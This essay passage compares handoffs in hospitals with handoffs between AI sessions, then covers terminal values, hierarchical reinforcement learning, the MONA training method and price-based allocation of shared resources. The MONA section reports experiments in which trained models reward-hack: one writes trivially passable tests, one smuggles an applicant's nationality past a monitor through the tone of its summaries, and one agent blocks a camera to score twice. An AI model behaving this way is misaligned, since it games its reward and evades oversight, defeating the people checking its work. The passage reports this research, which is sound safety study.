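These trials measured the combined effect of fatigue and handoffs. With longer shifts, the harm from tiredness and the benefit from continuity may both be small, or both may be substantial and cancel out. Neither trial specified how hospitals should organise the shorter shifts. First-year surgical residents also spend most of their time outside the operating room, so their hours may have little influence on surgical complications.

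An earlier trial had found a clear benefit from shorter shifts. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, residents in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more than on one with shifts of at most 16 hours. During the months with shorter shifts, the hospital added a fourth resident to the usual three, which kept the number of patients per resident steady.

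A trial called ROSTERS then tested shorter shifts in six American pediatric intensive care units between 2013 and 2017. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, and eight months on a rotation of day and night shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Doctors followed the residents around the clock, for 72,102 hours in all, and recorded suspected errors. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule was in force, classified each one.

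On the shorter shifts, residents slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1 and did better on tests, including one of reaction time. But they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. After adjustment for differences between units and periods, the error rate was 53% higher on the shorter shifts.

The trial's results suggest that more handoffs do not fully explain the rise in serious errors. The number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six units, but serious errors by residents rose at only three, stayed about the same at two, and fell by about three quarters at one. Serious errors that did not involve residents also rose, from 52.5 to 84.2 per 1,000 patient-days, although the trial had changed only the residents' schedules. Gaps in what one resident told the next could hardly explain all of that, and it looks more like strain on the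 whole unit. However, the observers knew which schedule was in force and may have watched more closely during one of them.

Unlike the Boston hospital, the units in ROSTERS had not hired extra residents, and the average number of patients per resident rose 31%, from 6.7 to 8.8. The three units with the most patients per resident at the start did worse on short shifts, and the one with the fewest did better. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, residents at one unit had four or five patients each before the trial, while those at another had ten. After the researchers adjusted for workload, short shifts were associated with 46% fewer serious errors, but this result depended on how they modeled workload. When they divided it into four bands instead of treating it as continuous, the reduction was 26%, and with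 three bands short shifts were associated with 32% more errors. The researchers called the workload finding exploratory.

Shorter shifts don't always leave doctors much fresher. A 2025 review, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, describes six randomised trials that measured outcomes such as sleepiness and attention. In some trials, doctors slept more, paid better attention or thought more clearly after shorter shifts, while in others there was no difference in sleepiness, fatigue or alertness. Splitting the work into shorter shifts may therefore add handoffs without giving doctors much more rest.

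### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

An operation provides a cleaner test because it has one patient and a clear beginning and end. If the anaesthetist leaves partway through, a colleague takes over and has minutes to learn what has happened so far. In Ontario, an anaesthetist who takes over completely bills under a special code, so researchers could find these handoffs in the province's records. They examined 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015, of whom 5,941 had a complete handoff. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a complete handoff had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

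The two groups were different before any handoff took place. Operations with a handoff lasted 321 minutes on average and 42% were urgent, compared with 199 minutes and 27% for those without one. This is confounding, in which something else, here a long and difficult operation, makes both the handoff and the bad outcome more likely. The Ontario researchers tried to remove it by weighting. They estimated each patient's probability of a handoff, p, from the patient's age and illnesses, the type and length of the operation and other recorded facts. They then counted each patient with a handoff as 1/p patients and each patient without one as 1/(1−p).

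Suppose the probability of a handoff, p, is 0.1 for a certain kind of long, urgent operation. Of 100 such patients, about 10 have a handoff and are each weighted by 10, while the other 90 or so are each weighted by 1.11. Each group then represents 100 patients. The method balances only recorded factors, so unrecorded ones, such as unexpected bleeding at four in the afternoon, can still differ between the groups.

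Weighting reduced the difference from 14.1 to 6.8 percentage points. Philip Jones, an anaesthetist who presented the result, estimated one additional patient with a bad outcome for every 15 handoffs (University of Michigan IHPI, 2018). Researchers in Germany then ran a trial called HandiCAP (*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*, 2022). They enrolled 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 hospitals and randomly decided whether each patient's anaesthetist would hand over during the operation. The table shows how much a handoff changed the percentage of patients with each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

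| Outcome within 30 days | Ontario, before weighting | Ontario, after weighting | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three below | +14.1 | +6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |
| Death | +2.6 | +1.2 (0.5 to 2.0) | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.2) |
| Return to hospital | +2.2 | +1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) | −2.7 (−5.9 to 0.6) |
| Major complication | +12.5 | +5.8 (3.6 to 7.9) | +0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) |

In the trial, patients with a handoff did slightly better overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Ontario and German confidence intervals for the combined outcome don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two results disagree.

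One likely reason is confounding that the weighting did not remove. The length of an operation is a particular problem, because an operation that goes wrong takes longer and is more likely to run past the end of the anaesthetist's working day, so the complication causes the handoff. Researchers who rely on records have to guess how much of the association arises this way, and their answers vary. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* cites an earlier study of more than 140,000 anaesthetics at an American university hospital that also found no association. But *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which covered 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, found more deaths after handoffs, both at 30 days and at one year.

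Among the 700 older patients in *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, the 102 with a complete handoff had longer and more complex operations and lost more blood. They were also younger on average and less likely to have high blood pressure, so not every difference put them at higher risk. With so many differences between the groups, the result depends heavily on which ones are corrected for and how.

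The handoffs may also have differed. HandiCAP excluded operations at night and at weekends, when a tired anaesthetist hands over to someone who may be covering several emergencies. According to notes published by Rethinking Clinical Trials on a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, one of the trial's leaders, German operating rooms have one anaesthetist who stays in the room and a more senior one who supervises three or four rooms at once. The new anaesthetist in the room could therefore have a supervisor who already knew the patient. The hospitals had no standard handoff protocol, but the researchers told the anaesthetists what information to pass on and let them decide how. So the trial gives good evidence that planned, supervised daytime handoffs do little harm, but weaker evidence about unplanned handoffs at night.

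Combining these studies doesn't settle the matter. A 2026 review, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, accepts both prospective and retrospective studies, and handoffs between specialists, trainees, nurses or assistants. Averaging their results would mix the bias of the record-based studies with differences between kinds of handoff.

### The benefit of a second doctor

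A handoff can also help, because the new doctor has not yet settled on an explanation of the case. Researchers at six emergency departments in France tested this while keeping the first doctor on the case. Three times a day, doctors briefly presented their cases to a colleague, who gave feedback. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician cross checking reduces ED adverse events*, half of the trial's 1,680 patients received these cross-checks. Adverse events affected 6.4% of them and 10.7% of the other patients. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* quotes the researchers' explanation that the colleague could cast "a fresh eye" on the patient's treatment and that presenting the case may have made the first doctor reconsider it.

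The plan for that trial, *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*, mentions an observational study of intensive care in which night cover by another doctor was associated with lower mortality. That result may be confounded in the same ways as the Ontario study. But if handoffs both lose knowledge and catch mistakes, a trial like HandiCAP measures their net effect, and a result near zero doesn't mean that nothing was lost.

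### How far the hospital results apply elsewhere

If I-PASS caused the drop in errors on the children's wards, poor handoffs had been responsible for nearly a quarter of all errors there. In HandiCAP, anaesthetists handed over patients without a standard protocol, and there was no measurable harm. The difference probably depends on how much the incoming doctor can see. A resident on the children's wards took over about eleven patients in one session, at two and a half minutes each, and most of them were in other rooms. The incoming anaesthetist takes over one patient, who is in front of them and connected to monitors, with the surgeon there to answer questions. Chen and colleagues found something similar with AI agents, which lost less when half-finished software stayed on disk than when their findings existed only in a working history.

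There is therefore decent support for the claim that losses of context are modest and recoverable, at least where the state of the work is easy to inspect or the workers follow a good handoff routine. Preventing these losses can take little extra time, as with the few extra seconds per patient under I-PASS. But the Boston hospital needed a fourth resident for every three to shorten shifts without overloading anyone, and the six units in ROSTERS may have made more errors because they lacked one.

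Several features of hospitals make their handoffs easier than the shop's. The day doctor usually comes back the next morning and remembers the patient, whereas the worker in an episode keeps only what is in the notes. A colleague can telephone the day doctor during the night, but an AI session that has ended can't answer questions, although its successor can search the log if someone kept one. In I-PASS, the receiver summarizes the handoff so that the sender can correct misunderstandings, which also requires both people to be present. A patient usually has a named senior doctor who remains in charge while residents come and go, a job the shop's owner does only in part.

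Doctors also share years of training, so they can convey a lot in a few words. Ten contractors with different backgrounds would have to spell out more. Successive sessions of the same AI model have an advantage here because their general training is identical, but they share the same blind spots, so a new session is less likely than another doctor to notice what the previous one missed.

Hospital patients also go through relatively few handoffs. Half of those in the ROSTERS units left within two days, and those on the I-PASS wards stayed about five days on average, so a patient might go through a dozen. A piece of software can go through hundreds, so a loss too small to detect in one handoff could still matter. None of these trials followed a single piece of work through that many handoffs.

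The benefit of handoffs in hospitals may not carry over to AI systems either. Hospitals accept handoffs because staff get tired. AI systems don't, and if newer models handle long contexts better, starting a fresh session will do less to make up for what is lost in the handoff.

Finally, these studies counted errors, complications and deaths, and such counts mostly pick up problems caused by missing information. A night doctor might give a restless patient a sleeping pill after an operation, leaving the patient too drowsy for physiotherapy the next morning and delaying discharge by a day. The pill would be a reasonable choice for that night, so a reviewer would probably record no error. As with the shop's discount codes, a better note might not change the doctor's decision.

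## Tradeoffs that a single episode cannot see

The night doctor who gave the sleeping pill and the worker who copied the price calculation each made a choice that was sensible for their own shift or week but caused problems for someone else later. A simplified version of the shop shows how much harm such choices can do, even when every worker has full notes and makes no mistakes.

Suppose that each of the ten sessions takes 4 hours. One worker can spend 3 extra hours restructuring the code, for example by gathering all the price calculations in one place, and this saves 1 hour in every later session. If nobody does it, the ten sessions take 40 hours. If the worker in week 1 does it, that session takes 7 hours and the other nine take 3 each, for a total of 34. But the owner judges each session by the hours it took, and restructuring adds 3 hours to the session in which it is done. All ten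 workers therefore leave the code alone, and the owner pays for 6 hours that she could have saved.

Restructuring saves time overall only if more than 3 sessions remain afterward. If the worker in week k does it, the total is 40 + 3 − (10 − k), or 33 + k hours, which is less than 40 in weeks 1 to 6, exactly 40 in week 7 and more after that. A worker can estimate the hours saved per session by reading the code, but can't tell from it how many more sessions the owner will buy. If the objective is ongoing, the owner may not know either. If each session has probability p of being followed by another, the expected number of later sessions is p + p² + p³ + …, or p/(1 − p), which exceeds 3 only when p is above 0.75.

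Telling the worker that nine sessions remain would supply the missing fact but no reason to act on it, because restructuring would still make week 1 look worse. Drexler expects rewards for finishing quickly and with few resources to discourage self-preservation. Those rewards would discourage restructuring too.

### Evidence from AI agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grew over 196 stages in total. Each stage began in a fresh session, and only the files carried over. In one problem, the agent first wrote a program that searches Python files. It then had to add two more languages, and at the last stage another three. An agent that built its first version around Python alone would have to rewrite much of it, but it learned of each new requirement only when that stage began.

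The researchers measured what they call structural erosion. They weighted each function in a program by its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten such paths. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 programs on GitHub. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding cases to it. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times from the first to the last. Some of that rise must come from the programs getting bigger, and the experiment can't show how much of it could have been avoided by better early decisions.

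A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid improved code quality at the start, but for most models quality then declined about as fast as it did without the prompt. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt did not specify how much correctness or time the agent should give up for cleaner code.

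Other evidence suggests that messy code is a smaller problem than broken code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out sequences of three real changes to Python projects. They attempted each later change twice with the same instructions and tests, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own. Starting from their own code, they solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks. When the researchers also required every earlier test to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. In about two thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test, and agents almost never repaired it. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, agents succeeded about as often as they did with the developers' code (56.6% and 54.3%).

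So most of the measured loss came from defects that one session left for the next, which better testing could catch without having to weigh present against future. However, three tasks are too few to reveal much of the loss in the shop example. Restructuring in the first of three sessions would take 3 hours and save 2, so leaving the code alone would be better. Pan and colleagues did find that agents used fewer tokens when their earlier change had already touched the functions that the next task needed. But the researchers could identify those functions only from the developers' later solution, which an agent could not have known.

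### Terminal values

The standard remedy comes from dynamic programming, a method for making a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the last one. The owner adds a terminal value to each session's score, a number for how much Friday's code is worth to later sessions. In the shop, the owner can use the number of hours the remaining sessions will need.

She calculates it backward from the last session. After session 9, one session remains, which takes 4 hours with untouched code and 3 with restructured code. She then steps back one session at a time, assuming at each step that later workers make the better choice. After session 1, the remaining sessions take 31 hours with untouched code, not 36, because the worker in week 2 can still restructure it.

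| After session | Hours still needed, code untouched | Hours still needed, code restructured | Credit for restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 27 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The credit a worker earns for leaving restructured code is the difference between the two columns of hours. In week 1, the credit of 4 hours exceeds the 3 extra hours, so the worker restructures the code and the total is 34. A worker who arrived in week 8 and found the code untouched would rightly leave it that way. Neither worker needs to know how many sessions remain, because the owner has already included that in the credit.

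Her numbers will usually be estimates. Let c(a) be the hours that a session spends if it chooses option a, let s(a) be the state that this option leaves behind, and let V(s) be the fewest hours in which later sessions could finish from state s. The best option, a*, makes c(a) + V(s(a)) as small as possible. Suppose that the owner uses an estimate U instead of V, and that U is never wrong by more than ε. The session then picks the option a that makes c(a) + U(s(a)) smallest, and

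c(a) + V(s(a)) ≤ c(a) + U(s(a)) + ε
≤ c(a*) + U(s(a*)) + ε
≤ c(a*) + V(s(a*)) + 2ε.

The first and third lines use the limit on the error. The second holds because the estimate for a was at least as good as the estimate for a*. A session can therefore add at most 2ε to the hours that would have followed from the best choice. The next session starts from whatever state the last one left and can also add at most 2ε, so the total loss is at most 2ε per boundary between sessions, or 18ε for the shop's nine boundaries. If the values are exact, ε is zero and splitting the work adds no hours through bad tradeoffs.

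Small errors can still add up to a large loss if they consistently favor the same choice. Suppose the owner's figure for restructured code is always 0.6 hours too high and her figure for untouched code is always 0.6 hours too low. The credit in weeks 1 to 6 drops from 4 hours to 2.8, which no longer covers the 3 extra hours, so nobody restructures. Each of the first six sessions loses 1 hour by putting off the restructuring, and the total is 40, the same as with no terminal value. If the errors were below half an hour, every session would choose correctly. For work that never ends, the total loss can grow without limit, although the average stays within 2ε per session.

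The owner can also include later sessions in each worker's score. If the score covered the next four sessions as well, a worker would restructure in week 1, because 7 + 4 × 3 = 19 hours is less than 5 × 4 = 20. Engineers use a similar approach, called receding horizon control, to steer physical systems. The controller plans over a limited period, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, note that this gives the best possible control if each plan counts the exact value of the state it ends in. For the systems they studied, the error from using an approximate value shrinks exponentially as the planning period gets longer.

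Very short plans can work too. According to *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023), the loss over an infinite period can stay bounded even when the controller plans one step at a time, as long as its terminal values meet certain conditions. One condition is that the values overstate future costs. These guarantees apply to systems that engineers can describe with equations, so they don't cover a shop's software, which nobody has equations for.

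The owner is also badly placed to supply the number. She knows which features she plans to buy, but not what the code is like, and the worker has the opposite problem. Someone would have to put the two together every week and revise the estimate as plans change, and whether that person would then be the one pursuing the open-ended goal is a separate question. (A price on a shared resource can guide workers who need it at the same time in much the same way.)

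### A room with two exits

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers in the field ran into this problem when they divided large tasks into subtasks. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates it with a robot that has to get from one room to a goal in the next. Two doors connect the rooms, and the robot loses 1 point for every move. The programmer divides the task into two subtasks, leaving the first room and then walking to the goal.

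The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot stands 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower. The subtask of leaving the room ends at either door, so the robot learns to take the nearer one and reaches the goal in 2 + 6 = 8 moves. It completes each subtask in the fewest possible moves, but going through the upper door would have taken only 4 + 2 = 6 moves in total.

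Dietterich calls a solution like this recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask is solved as well as possible by its own measure, given how the subtasks below it are solved. A hierarchically optimal solution, which here means leaving by the upper door, earns the highest total reward possible with the same division into subtasks. Even that solution can earn less than an agent working on the undivided task would, because the division may rule out the best course of action.

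The programmer can fix this by assigning a terminal value to each door. With −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, the robot compares −4 − 2 with −2 − 6 and chooses the upper door. These values work for every starting position in the room. But they are the negatives of the route lengths beyond the doors, which the programmer has to know or guess before the robot has learned anything.

Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that guesses the values of the subtasks' possible endings, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses from the result and repeats. It eventually finds the hierarchically optimal solution, but the repetition may take as long as solving the problem without subtasks. Dietterich instead used cruder values that relied on the programmer's judgment, with 0 for the endings the programmer wanted and a large penalty, such as −100, for any others. This worked very well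 on his test problems, but these values only distinguish success from failure, so the robot could not use them to choose which door to take.

He also had a reason to settle for recursive optimality. A subtask that ignores what comes afterwards can be reused for many goals. The same routine for leaving the room works whether the goal is next door or across the building, while a routine with −2 and −6 built in works for only one goal. Drexler's services are appealing for a similar reason, since a client can use a translation service without explaining what the translation is for. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that the programmer can still restore hierarchical optimality for a particular subtask by giving it the relevant facts, such as the robot's destination. The routine then has to learn a separate answer for each destination, and its score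 still has to count the distance left to travel.

A badly chosen ending can cause an endless loop, not just a few wasted moves. Suppose the robot can also walk back to the first room, and the second subtask ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. The shop could get into a similar loop if sessions took turns adding and deleting the two-second wait while the owner marked each task as done.

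### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A terminal value adds the future to a session's reward, which can bring back the danger that bounded episodes were meant to avoid if the value depends on what happens later. If the owner sets the credit on Friday from the code as it stands, the worker gains nothing by influencing the following week. But if she waits ten weeks and bases the credit on the hours actually spent, the worker has a reason to care about everything that affects those hours, including how she counts them.

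Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method for AI systems on this difference. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would reject if they understood it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the sum of the present reward and all later ones. Under MONA, it adjusts an action a in situation s to increase only

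r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A step in MONA corresponds to a session at the shop, and A does the work of the terminal value.

The researchers prove that, under perfect training, MONA finds the best possible behaviour if A equals the value of the future under that behaviour, as dynamic programming would predict. If A instead reflects how an expert would continue, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They also show that a system trained this way has no incentive to influence later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence A, for instance by making a human rater believe that a bad action is good.

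In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better.

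The second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model passed nationality from the first step to the second through the tone of its summary, which the monitor did not detect. It called an applicant's spare income "very little" when she was English but left that out when she was Welsh with the same finances. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

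In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, the agent moved around a small grid and earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to push one block in front of the camera and then score twice, while with MONA it learned to score once, as the designers intended.

The overseer differed between the experiments. In the first two, approval came from a language model's scores for the first step, which were the same in both kinds of training. These scores provided little foresight, so the results mainly show what happens when training stops passing later rewards back to earlier actions. In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated approval from the behaviour they wanted, so the approval signal already contained the solution.

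### The price of MONA and the source of approval

In these experiments, MONA gave up little that anyone would want. On the loans it scored lower than ordinary training, but about as high as possible without using nationality. On the programming problems it lost only measured reward. However, the researchers chose all these tasks because cheating would increase the reward. They also tried a fourth task, a series of auctions in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents never settled on collusion, so the comparison was inconclusive.

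The loss should appear in tasks where no overseer would recognise the best strategy. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have found it only with difficulty, if at all. They don't recommend the method for current systems, which they consider weak enough for developers to detect and correct most reward hacking.

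One way to get better foresight is to see what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it still learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to that signal. As the 2ε bound measures accuracy, this approval was probably more accurate than a rater's guess, since it came from an actual result. But the bound measures loss against the score the designers wrote down, and that score rewarded using nationality.

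For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues order the sources of approval from least to most dependent on outcomes. The first and safest is an overseer who approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. The second is an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be, which allows plans that the overseer could follow but not invent. An overseer could also ask a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, though, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, leading to approval of a trick that the overseer did not understand. The last overseer waits for the real outcome, which makes MONA ordinary reinforcement learning.

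A longer planning period creates a similar conflict. When the researchers added noise to the approval on the grid, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well, much as a controller with a poor terminal value does better with a longer planning period. But planning over more steps also made the agent more likely to block the camera. So a developer whose overseer has poor foresight has to choose between lower performance and a greater risk of cheating.

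*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up preprint, tested what happens when the overseer has to learn to judge. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples from the game, one to estimate how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to cheating. The difference between the two estimates served as approval. The table compares the best run with the original researchers' published results for a neural network trained on the same game.

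| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from the known solution | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, approval from the classifiers | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence either way. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. Short training alone might explain why the agent rarely managed the task, and an agent that weak has little chance to cheat. It is still unclear whether a learned overseer's approval can be good enough to teach the task without also rewarding the cheat.

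## Coordinating separate tasks through prices

A terminal value lets one session take account of later ones. Workers who do their tasks in the same week have a different conflict, because they need the same limited resources at the same time. Suppose the shop's owner hires three workers for one week, one to build the past-orders page, one to build the returns form and one to speed up the checkout. They share one computer for testing changes without affecting real customers, and it can run tests for 90 hours that week. All three want more than their share. Each knows how much more testing would help their own task but knows nothing about the other two, and the owner doesn't understand the tasks well enough to divide the hours.

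### Hayek's tin example

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that whole economies face this problem, because the knowledge needed to use resources well never exists in one place. A committee of experts may have the scientific knowledge, but much else that matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or who has spare stock. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central planner because they lump together things that differ in quality or location. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, but that person also needs to know how the decision fits in with everyone else's.

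Hayek's example is tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers then use less of it, and some switch to substitutes. The prices of the substitutes rise, so their users economise too. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to. Hayek compares the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer watches only a few dials.

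A price is therefore a very short handoff, and nobody has to guess what its reader will need. Someone deciding how much tin to use needs only one fact about the rest of the world, how scarce tin is, and the price supplies it. But the worker in week 7 had to decide whether the two-second wait was safe to delete, which depended on why the wait was there. A price on deleting it could have replaced the missing sentence only if whoever set the price already knew the reason.

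Hayek claimed only that prices move people in the right direction without anyone giving an order, not that the results are perfect. He also argued that even a single mind with complete information would need something like prices. To avoid reworking the entire plan after every small change, it would give each scarce resource a number for what that resource is worth elsewhere in the plan. Economists and engineers call this number a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a shared, limited resource. It is useful even without an actual market.

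### Finding a price for the test computer

Engineers have a method for finding such a number when the people who know the tasks are separate from whoever manages the resource. Lecture slides by the Stanford engineer Stephen Boyd, *Decomposition Methods*, call it dual decomposition. Let xᵢ be the hours that task i receives and vᵢ(xᵢ) what those hours add to the value of its result. The owner wants to

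maximise v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃), subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 90.

She announces a charge of λ for each hour. Each worker separately chooses the xᵢ that makes vᵢ(xᵢ) − λxᵢ as large as possible and tells her only that number of hours. She then changes the charge according to the rule

new λ = λ + α × (hours requested − 90),

and never lets it fall below zero. The charge rises when the workers ask for too many hours and falls when they ask for too few. The number α, the step size, determines how strongly it reacts.

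Suppose that x hours of testing are worth √x to the past-orders page and 2√x to each of the other tasks, in hundreds of dollars, so each hour adds less than the one before. For a task worth a√x, one more hour adds about a/(2√x). The worker asks for hours until this equals the charge λ, which happens at x = a²/(4λ²). The owner starts with λ = 0.2 and uses a step size of 0.001.

| Round | Charge per hour | Past orders | Returns form | Checkout | Total hours requested |
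|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 56.25 |
| 2 | 0.1663 | 9.0 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 0.1577 | 10.1 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 90.5 |
| 4 | 0.1582 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 89.9 |

The charge settles near 0.158, with 10 hours for past orders and 40 for each of the other two tasks. If the owner had started at 0.1, the workers would have asked for 225 hours and the charge would have risen instead. The final division is worth √10 + 2√40 + 2√40, or 28.46. The owner found this division without learning anything about the value of any task, and without the workers learning anything about the value of each other's tasks.

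No other division is better. For any charge λ, a division of the 90 hours can't be worth more than the workers' total gains after paying for the hours they prefer, plus 90λ, the charge for all the available hours. This is because each worker's gain is the largest possible at that charge, and unused hours only lower the actual total. At a charge of 0.2 this bound, called the dual bound, is 11.25 + 18 = 29.25. At 0.158 it is 28.46, which is exactly what the requested hours are worth. The owner can also use the bound to decide when to stop. If the workers report their gains in round 1, she knows then that she can't do better than 29.25.

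The method gains more when the tasks differ more. If the owner gave each worker 30 hours, the result would be worth 27.39, a loss of about 4%, and she might reasonably decide that three rounds of messages are not worth the trouble. If the checkout were worth 10√x instead of 2√x, an equal split would lose about 27%.

She can also use the charge to decide whether to change the limit. At 0.158, one more hour would add about $15.80 to the value of the week's work, so she should rent extra testing time if it costs less than that per hour.

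### Workers who misstate what they need

The method relies on workers responding to the charge as though they had to pay it. Suppose the past-orders worker doesn't care about the charge and behaves as if the page were worth 2√x. All three workers then make equal requests, and the owner gets the equal split and its 4% loss.

A worker who cares about the charge may have a reason to ask for too little. If the returns worker asks for 30 hours at any charge, the charge settles at 0.144 and the worker's gain after paying it rises from 6.32 to 6.62. The total value of the work falls to about 28.3, less than 1% below its maximum. With a hundred workers, one worker's request would hardly affect the charge, so a worker would gain little by asking for less.

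An AI service responds to the charge only if its training or instructions make it do so, for example by rewarding it for finishing with few resources. In the earlier example, such rewards discouraged restructuring because nothing offset them. Here the charge reflects what the other tasks lose, so a service that economises in response is doing what the owner wants. However, each service's estimate of its own value still has to include any benefit to later work, so terminal values are still needed.

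### Two projects that both need 60 hours

The square-root tasks produce value with any number of hours, but many real tasks are worth nothing until they are complete. Suppose that two projects are each worth 10 after 60 hours of testing and nothing before then. With 90 hours available, the owner can finish only one, for a total of 10.

No charge leads to that outcome by itself. Below 1/6 per hour, each project costs less than the 10 it is worth, so each worker asks for 60 hours, 120 in total. Above 1/6, neither asks for any. The updating rule can alternate between charges below and above 1/6 forever. At exactly 1/6, each project costs what it is worth, so both workers are indifferent, and the charge gives them no way to agree on who should go ahead.

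The same trouble can arise even when suitable prices exist. Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues point out in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* that the lowest prices at which supply matches demand always leave some buyers indifferent between options, so the buyers may have to coordinate with one another.

The dual bound here is 2 × max(0, 10 − 60λ) + 90λ, and its lowest value is 15, at λ = 1/6. The best possible result is 10, so there is a gap of 5, called a duality gap. It arises because the calculation treats half a project as worth half as much, although half a project can't be delivered. One and a half projects would use exactly 90 hours and be worth 15.

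The gap matters less when there are many small tasks. The next table divides the same 120 hours of work, worth 20 in total, into tasks of different sizes.

| Number of tasks | Hours per task | Value per task | Best total in 90 hours | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 15 |

A theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman explains the pattern. Each task can be treated as a menu of options, each with its hours and its value. The dual bound is calculated as though every mixture of options on a menu were available, such as half of "do it" and half of "skip it". The theorem implies that, however many tasks there are, reaching the bound requires mixtures for at most one task when there is one shared resource, and at most three when there are three. If the owner drops those tasks, she loses at most their value, which is a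 small part of the total when every task is small.

Dividing work into smaller tasks therefore makes prices more accurate, but it adds handoffs and isn't always possible. A half-finished restructuring of the shop's price calculations, for example, may be worse than none. The gap is widest when there are only a few large projects, but the owner can then compare the combinations directly. With two projects, she just picks one. Cases with a few dozen large projects competing for several resources are harder, because there are too many combinations to check by hand and the projects are still large enough for the gap to matter.

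In a description of a research project, the economist Paul Milgrom links fixed costs and indivisible goods to the risk that firms, and even whole societies, get stuck with an inefficient arrangement that no participant can improve alone. He suggests that a more centralised approach can sometimes get them out of it when decisions strongly reinforce one another.

### Congestion control on the Internet

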